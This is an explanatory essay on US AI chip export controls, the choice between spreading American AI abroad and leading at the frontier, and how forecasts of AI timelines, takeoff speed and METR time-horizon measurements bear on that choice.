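# AI timelines, takeoff speed and the choice between spreading AI worldwide and leading at the frontier

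## Two national AI strategies and the terms used to describe them

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) usually want their companies' AI to spread widely, at home and abroad, and want those companies to build the most capable systems before a rival's companies do. A single policy often serves both aims. Cheap electricity, for example, helps a company develop its next model and serve its existing customers. The aims conflict when there is not enough money, chips, energy or diplomatic effort for both, and a government has to put one first.

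The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. An *adoption-first strategy* prioritizes wide use of the country's AI, at home and abroad, when this competes with frontier development. A *frontier-first strategy* prioritizes having the most capable AI systems before rivals do, when this competes with adoption. A government that subsidizes both research and use has not yet chosen either strategy, because the choice arises only where more of one means less of the other.

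Chips are the clearest case. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, opened a way for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a general presumption of refusal with conditional case-by-case review. According to the text in the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that production for China will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments to China and Macau also may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States. Factory capacity is scarce, so a chip made for export can mean one fewer for an American lab, and on that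 point BIS put American buyers first even as it loosened exports.

### Training, running and the AI stack

Developers *train* an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. These numbers, called the *model weights*, store what the model has learned. *Running* the model, which engineers call "inference", means computing its answer to a request. Developers pay most of the cost of training before the model has any customers, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users and tasks.

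Both strategies need *compute*, the processing capacity of AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Analysts measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is in the class of models at around 10^25 operations, and its training took roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips faces a smaller version of the national choice, because a chip that is training the next model cannot serve customers at the same time.

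A model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained model without paying for the training, which is why governments worry about theft. Developers of *closed* models keep the weights on their own or trusted servers and let customers use the model over the internet. People abroad can therefore use a closed model while its weights stay in the developer's country. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the file, so anyone with enough compute can run and modify the model. This helps the model spread, but the developer cannot recall it or control who runs it.

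The *AI stack* is the set of layers that make up a working AI service: chips, data centers, data, models, security and applications. Different countries can supply different layers of one service, which makes it harder to say whose AI a country has adopted.

### Three things that "adoption" can mean

In policy debate, "diffusion" covers use at home, a country's share of use abroad, and sales of chips. Use at home means how many of a country's own firms, agencies and people work with AI, and how much they do with it. Share of use abroad depends on whose models and services other countries rely on. Chip sales are exports of hardware, on which a buyer can run any model, including a competitor's.

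A country can export chips without increasing the use of its own AI. Malaysia had planned so much data center construction that CSIS expected it to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, with nearly half of its projected 2027 capacity suited to Nvidia's advanced chips. CSIS also expected ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027. An American chip in one of these data centers counts as an American export, but if ByteDance uses it to serve its own models, it adds to China's share of AI use abroad. Chip sales are therefore part of an adoption-first strategy only to the extent that they lead people to use the exporting country's AI or keep them dependent on its hardware. How far they do either is disputed.

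"Diffusion" can also be confusing. It means the spread of AI use through firms, governments and countries, as distinct from *catch-up*, in which a rival gains the ability to build comparable AI. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule dealt with both, because the chips that run AI services can also train new models.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The present American policy began with a change of goal, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out in September 2022 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For some of them, such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

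Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and supercomputer components. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) listed the official reasons as weapons development, faster military decisions and human rights abuses such as surveillance. The announcement mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but not machines that match or exceed human intelligence.

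In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. The limits below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and from CSIS, which also lists the countries.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
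|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit on purchases |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or 100,000 under an agreement with Washington |
| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | Presumption of refusal |

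Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward a country's cap. A company based in the middle tier could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met security standards. BIS set the caps in units of processing power, so they allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. CSIS calculated that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the benchmark at the time, had the same processing power as about 13,200 of the GB300 chips due later in 2025.

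The rule also required American firms that wanted a general permit for data centers abroad to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and allied countries, with no more than 7% in any single country outside this group. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted open-weight models. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls these the first export controls on model weights.

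The rule was meant to spread American AI as well as restrict it, though it has a reputation as a pure restriction. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Sullivan said that it would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI spread globally. Restriction fairly clearly took priority, since other countries could have American AI so long as frontier training stayed in those countries. CSIS thought the drawbacks might be too great, because middle-tier countries, deliberately kept a generation behind, could turn to open-weight models, where Chinese developers were strong, or assemble their own AI stack. It allowed that Washington might accept those drawbacks if it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) within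 two or three years.

The rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The October 2022 controls on China remained in force.

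Legally rescinding the Diffusion Rule took another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Meanwhile the administration drafted, and in March 2026 withdrew, a requirement for US approval of AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, on November 19, 2026. The same regulation added restrictions, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a license to supply data centers anywhere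 that provide significant compute to companies based in China, and to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

### How the idea of a race to AGI reached Washington

The official documents explain little of why a lead in AI came to seem so urgent. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history from the news site Transformer, begins in 2017, when China alarmed American defense circles by publishing a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some people around the commission and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology then took posts in the Biden administration and worked on the 2022 controls.

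Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Short timelines* meant that AGI was close. *Fast takeoff* meant that it would arrive suddenly, though more precisely, takeoff speed is how fast AI improves once AI does much of the AI research. *Decisive strategic advantage* meant that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who accepted all three had a strong reason to slow China down, and restricting its access to chips was the obvious way to do it. Transformer traces the ideas to AI companies, Schmidt's circle, and research institutes and fellowships funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

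Several scholars interviewed by Transformer think the story of a race to decisive advantage in AI misdescribes China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the Chinese government treats AI as a tool for its economic and social goals. Graham Webster of Stanford finds little in Chinese discussion like the American story of one lab crossing a threshold first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Their strongest evidence is that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. A published industrial plan is also weak evidence of what a government would do if AGI looked near.

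Transformer's history also calls for some caution. Its author is a critic of the race narrative, and the article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the site's main funder. Shared funders and former employers make influence plausible but don't show how large it was. The article also lists model weights among the items covered by the October 2022 controls, but the BIS announcement does not include them, and Steptoe dates the first such controls to 2025. The account is more convincing for the years after ChatGPT than for the 2022 decision, which the military reasons on the record may be enough to explain.

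### Who tends to hold each position

Sullivan and other Biden officials favor the frontier-first strategy, as do members of Congress who want strict controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November 2026 regulation because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies should scale up quickly while denying rivals key chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" and then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers.

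The best-known advocate of adoption is David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. He defines winning as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025), and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter controls. Both camps include companies with commercial interests, since Nvidia earns money on every chip it exports and Anthropic sells frontier models.

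Many people fit neither description. Sheehan and Webster doubt the race story, but that doubt does not commit them to maximizing American exports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense research institute, faulted the Biden administration in *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024) for basing most of its AI strategy on uncertain projections about frontier models, yet wanted faster progress on those models as well as on other uses of AI. The Trump administration has moved between the positions. Its 2025 AI Action Plan pursues both aims, and BIS (2026) announced the November restrictions on China's remote access to American chips in the same statement that promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

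## Why the choice is said to depend on forecasts

Supporters of both strategies mostly want the same things for their country: security, growth and influence over how the world uses AI. A common explanation for their disagreement is that they have different forecasts of how AI will develop.

1. Wide adoption and frontier development compete for scarce resources.
2. A frontier lead is worth most if very powerful AI arrives soon, improves fast and is hard to copy.
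3. Wide adoption is worth most if AI improves gradually and models become commodities, with many suppliers offering near-equivalent ones.
4. So people with the same goals choose different strategies because they forecast differently.

### What the two aims compete for

Compute is the obvious shared resource, and for most of 2026 it looked very scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. But in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia chips. 财联社 (Cailian Press), relaying The Information's figures in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks.

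So scarcity can ease quickly, but Cailian Press attributes the easing partly to the new US export rules, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the American market. If restricting foreign buyers makes chips cheaper at home, then foreign and domestic users were competing for the same chips, which is the premise. Frontier developers may also not have benefited. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips, confirmed a price cut for small clusters but said that prices were still rising for the large ones used to train big models.

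The two aims would conflict even if chips were plentiful. *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, states, "Diffusion and security pull in opposite directions." A country protects its lead by guarding its model weights and limiting who may host them, but to gain users abroad it has to offer access and often some local control.

### When a lead pays and when adoption pays

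The three conditions affect the value of a lead in different ways. Timing determines whether the lead brings benefits before the harm from neglecting adoption builds up. Takeoff speed determines whether a head start of a few months grows into a large gap in capability. The difficulty of copying determines how long the leader is the only one with that capability.

If all three are favorable, the gains from leading could be enormous. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that "even a narrow lead could prove decisive" if progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September 2026, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Mike Elgan quotes and disputes this remark in *Let's compete with China on AI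 social impact* (2026), arguing that China quickly picks up American advances wherever they originate.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal explains how the course of AI development would affect geopolitics. Many leaders of frontier labs expect *scaling laws* to keep holding, meaning models will keep improving at predictable rates as developers add data, compute and model size. If they are right, Segal thinks superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform the strategic landscape. If frontier models also still need colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital, and AI can rapidly improve itself, countries that are behind would never catch up. Starting positions would then matter a great deal. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%.

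Segal considers this path uncertain because other researchers doubt it and bottlenecks could slow progress. Governments in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal advises the US government to prepare for an uncertain distribution of power.

The case for adoption starts from the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that these technologies change the balance of power late and indirectly, by raising productivity across many industries. On that view, the countries that use a technology most widely gain the most, regardless of who invented it. Commoditization strengthens the case. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged roughly 4% of OpenAI's price for a comparable model, according to Rhodium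 Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. An AI company facing such competition earns little extra for having the best model, and more of the advantage goes to whoever holds the cloud contracts, sets the standards and has the loyalty of software developers. *Diffuse and Democratize*, published by Georgetown's law school, describes the contest as being over what the world "will use, trust, and depend on".

Gradual progress and commoditization need not occur together, though. If AI improved very fast but rivals copied each advance within weeks, a frontier lead would be worth far less than fast progress alone suggests.

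### Carnegie's three export strategies

The best evidence that forecasts divide the camps is *The AI Export Dilemma*, a December 2024 study by Sam Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment. Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers in the United States, and with officials and analysts in places such as Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh, and sorted their views on American AI exports into three strategies.

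*Control* would keep advanced chips, large data centers and frontier model weights within a small group of close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea but not India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Its supporters worry that a host government could steal the weights from a data center on its territory, or seize the site when a breakthrough looked near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some also fear that with more countries at the frontier, nobody would have time for careful safety testing.

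Winter-Levy uses *diffusion* to mean a strategy of getting American AI into foreign markets as fast as possible, while China still lacks the chips to compete. Customers who have built their business on one cloud service find it costly to switch, so the first supplier has an advantage. Supporters of this strategy also expect restrictions to backfire. American export controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow, and Britain's controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms.

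*Leverage* would trade access to American AI for concessions, such as better data center security or a break with the Chinese company Huawei. Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was moving toward this approach. It depends on judging correctly how badly other countries need American chips. If Washington misjudges this, it could give up a strategic technology for too little in return, or ask for so much that it pushes partners toward China.

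Winter-Levy found that supporters of control and supporters of diffusion often disagree about timing. Supporters of control often think that astonishing breakthroughs are close and could come abruptly, so holding rivals back even briefly may be worth the downsides. Supporters of diffusion sometimes expect AI to take decades to spread through economies and militaries. Winter-Levy also predicted that a stark demonstration of some new AI capability would make control more appealing.

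The words "often" and "sometimes" are important qualifications. Winter-Levy did not count how many people held each combination of views, and calls the three groups "crude, stylized". The study's account of who supports diffusion starts with business interests, not analysts with long timelines. Supporters of leverage have no typical timeline, since they include both advocates of AI safety standards and diplomats looking for bargaining power. The study also covers only exports, and a country can keep its chips at home without using them to build better models. These points support a modest version of the argument, in which forecasts are one important source of disagreement among several.

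### A worked example with two futures

A small table makes it possible to see how much the forecast matters. The payoffs are purely illustrative, in arbitrary units of national benefit.

| Future | Adoption-first | Frontier-first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual: AI improves slowly and economies absorb it over decades | 10 | 6 |
| Fast: powerful AI arrives soon, improves fast and is hard to copy | 0 | 30 |

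Let *p* be the probability of the fast future. The average payoff of each strategy, weighted by probability, is then:

- adoption-first: 10 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 10 − 10*p*
- frontier-first: 6 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p* = 6 + 24*p*

The two averages are equal when 34*p* = 4, so the break-even probability is 4/34, or about 12%. Above that, frontier-first has the higher average. A government that thought the gradual future four times as likely as the fast one would put *p* at 20%, and it should still choose frontier-first, which would average 10.8 compared with 8 for adoption. With these payoffs, a supporter of adoption has to believe that the fast future is very unlikely, not just less likely than the gradual one.

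The same calculation works for any payoffs. If adoption-first is better by *a* in the gradual future and frontier-first is better by *b* in the fast one, the break-even probability of the fast future is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Only these differences matter, so anything that raises both payoffs in the same future by the same amount, such as cheaper electricity, does not change the choice.

Now suppose that rivals can easily catch up. In the fast future, a leader gains less because rivals soon match it, and a country that neglected the frontier loses less because it can copy. If the payoffs in that future are 8 for adoption-first and 12 for frontier-first, the advantage of frontier-first drops from 30 to 4, and the break-even probability rises to 4/8, or 50%. Someone who thinks catch-up is equally likely to be easy or hard would use the average advantage of 17, which gives a break-even probability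 of 4/21, or about 19%. Two people with the same forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can therefore choose differently because they have different views on how easily rivals can copy the leader.

The result also depends heavily on the largest number in the table, which nobody knows how to measure. If the lead is worth 300 instead of 30, the break-even probability falls to 1.3%. Bessent's remark in effect makes that number even larger, so that almost any chance of a fast future justifies putting the frontier first. People who reject that conclusion usually reject the payoff as well as the probability. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

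The example simplifies the choice by treating it as all or nothing. It also assumes that the strategy doesn't affect the probability of the fast future, although a government that spends heavily on frontier AI may make that future more likely.

### Adoption as a way to pay for the frontier

The most damaging objection to the argument is that the two aims may advance each other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) warns that if Chinese firms captured the global AI market, they would gain the revenue and data to out-innovate American ones. It therefore recommends selling the whole American AI stack abroad, alongside export controls, to widen the American lead.

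Anthropic is an example of how this can work. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $11.6 billion, about twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute, though it has other costs too (Emily Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a report on its stock-market filing (东方财富网 (East Money), *Anthropic IPO文件显示*, 2026).

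Better models also bring in more users. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls model capability a primary driver of adoption. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells frontier models, but its sales offer some support. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'.

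In the table, complementarity changes an adoption-first country's payoff in the fast future. If sales abroad keep its labs close to the frontier, that payoff might be 20 instead of 0, which would raise the break-even probability from 12% to 4/14, or about 29%. If the payoff reached 30, adoption-first would be at least as good in both futures, and the choice would no longer depend on the forecast.

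One reply from the argument's defenders is that investors as well as customers pay for frontier development, so a lab can stay ahead before it has a large market. Mowshowitz puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, against a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But $131 billion of the money raised was still on hand, so investors had covered little of the company's spending so far. The reply is stronger for future spending, because Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Investors will lend or invest that much only if they expect customers to follow.

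Another reply is that only some kinds of adoption pay for frontier research. ByteDance's use of American chips in Malaysia, for instance, brings American labs no revenue. And if two thirds of a leading lab's revenue comes from its home country, that country can get most of that funding without an aggressive export policy.

Defenders can also point out that aims may support each other over several years but still conflict in the short term, because revenue earned next year cannot increase the supply of chips this month. Anthropic warns investors of a small version of this problem in its filing: Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of its compute, but they also compete with it and could put their own needs first. Many government decisions are short-term choices of this kind, such as whether to license a shipment of chips to a foreign buyer.

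The complementarity of capability and adoption is also a reason not to neglect adoption if AI advances quickly. Anthropic ranks capability as the most important part of the competition, but accepts that China could overcome a capability deficit by adopting near-frontier models faster and selling them cheaply around the world. A capability lead may be worth much less than 30 if the models aren't put to use outside the laboratory.

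### Disagreement among people who share a forecast

The argument also depends on both camps having the same goals, and often they do not. Anton Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) distinguishes three ideas of winning: military superiority, economic dominance through sales, and a sphere of influence built on access to AI. A planner preparing for war with China and a trade official trying to raise exports could agree on every forecast date and still choose differently. Leicht argues that technical facts should partly settle which goal makes sense. If AI turns out to be mainly a military technology, little is lost by locking it down, but if its value is mainly economic, a lead is worth something only once people use the technology.

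Some arguments for adoption hardly depend on forecasts. Jane Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. Those reasons apply now, regardless of when more powerful AI arrives.

Commercial interests are harder to separate from forecasts, because a company can adopt whichever forecast suits its business. A chipmaker gains from exports in both the gradual and the fast future, so it has little reason to change position when the evidence on timelines changes. An official who favors exports only because powerful AI seems distant should change position once the probability passes the break-even point. Following the same people over several years would show how many are of each type, but Winter-Levy's interviews took place within three months.

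The choice also depends on trust, because a frontier lead is worth 30 only if someone would use it well. Segal points out that private firms hold the most advanced capabilities and understand them better than regulators do, and that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. People who distrust the government, the companies or both may expect a fast future and still not want either to have a decisive advantage. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control AI that became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Defenders of seeking a lead can answer that a rival's lead would be worse, but that is a judgment about governments, not the speed of AI.

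In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organization Forethought takes rapid self-improvement seriously but would still hold frontier research below its maximum speed, for safety, while continuing to deploy AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar expectation. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not a research lead of a few months. The extra compute could run more AI workers across the economy and the military even if the two countries' models were equally good.

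Parrack's case still depends on forecasts, though not on when powerful AI arrives. One is that export controls will keep China short of chips. Another is that more compute will make research faster. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might work about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If either forecast proved wrong, slowing down would harm the United States more than Parrack expects.

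## AI timelines and how long each strategy takes to pay off

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular milestone, and forecasters use very different milestones. One may mean AI that can take over AI research, while another means AI that outperforms professionals in every office job, so their dates can be twenty years apart without contradicting each other. Governments also have to compare any date with the time their own policies take to work. A program that needs five years to produce results is a poor choice if AI transforms the balance of power in two.

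### Current forecasts and their milestones

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers without humans over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

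They used several methods. One projects the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and puts the milestone in July or September 2027. Another extends the speedup AI company staff report in their own work, which gives mid-2028. A third extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, which gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match current conditions, gives February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, since several rely on recent data about one company.

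The forecast has also moved quickly. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is AI that companies would keep even if it meant losing all their human software engineers. In August Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the group's other members, still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The biggest influence on the November revision was the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that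 much by November.

Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in 2026, Sentinel had published a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, so its dates also seem to depend on the wording of the question. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a roundup that also covers many skeptics, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target, rather than a forecast, of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

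The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Its milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

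### METR's measurements of task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task must take people for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, however long the model itself works. A stricter version requires 80% success.

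AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has grown very fast. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year. If it continued, AI would complete tasks of a full work year, about 2,000 hours, by mid-2028.

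The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

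*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take them 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The larger doubt is whether the test resembles real work. Software tasks with checkable answers suit current training methods, which reward models for correct results. METR's update added tasks that need more judgment, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

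Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, not a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used a general index of AI capability to estimate 80% horizons on METR's scale. These estimates were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. The comparison relies on the index instead of direct METR results, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but the resulting errors would have to be very large to account for a gap of more than thirtyfold.

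### Why the forecasts disagree

Definitions explain part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, describes a large survey of AI researchers that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Framing the same milestone differently can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

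But the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts clearly disagree about more than definitions. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks takes at least as much skill as beating 90th-percentile professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of the easier one by 2039 (80% × 25%). The cost limit and the need for a commercial product could delay the experts' milestone by a few years, but hardly by more than a decade.

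The survey came half a year before the evidence that moved the AI Futures Project, so the experts might give earlier dates now. They may also doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to other professional work. Even people who accept METR's trend disagree about what it implies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would amount to automating a company's coding, or whether any finite one would. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

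### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of recent AI progress were too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. These findings suit Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but Todd also reports making several forecasts that were too slow.

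Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. So far, capabilities seem to have advanced somewhat more slowly than the boldest forecasts predicted, but much faster than the typical expert expected. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now, so fast capability growth may not mean fast economic change.

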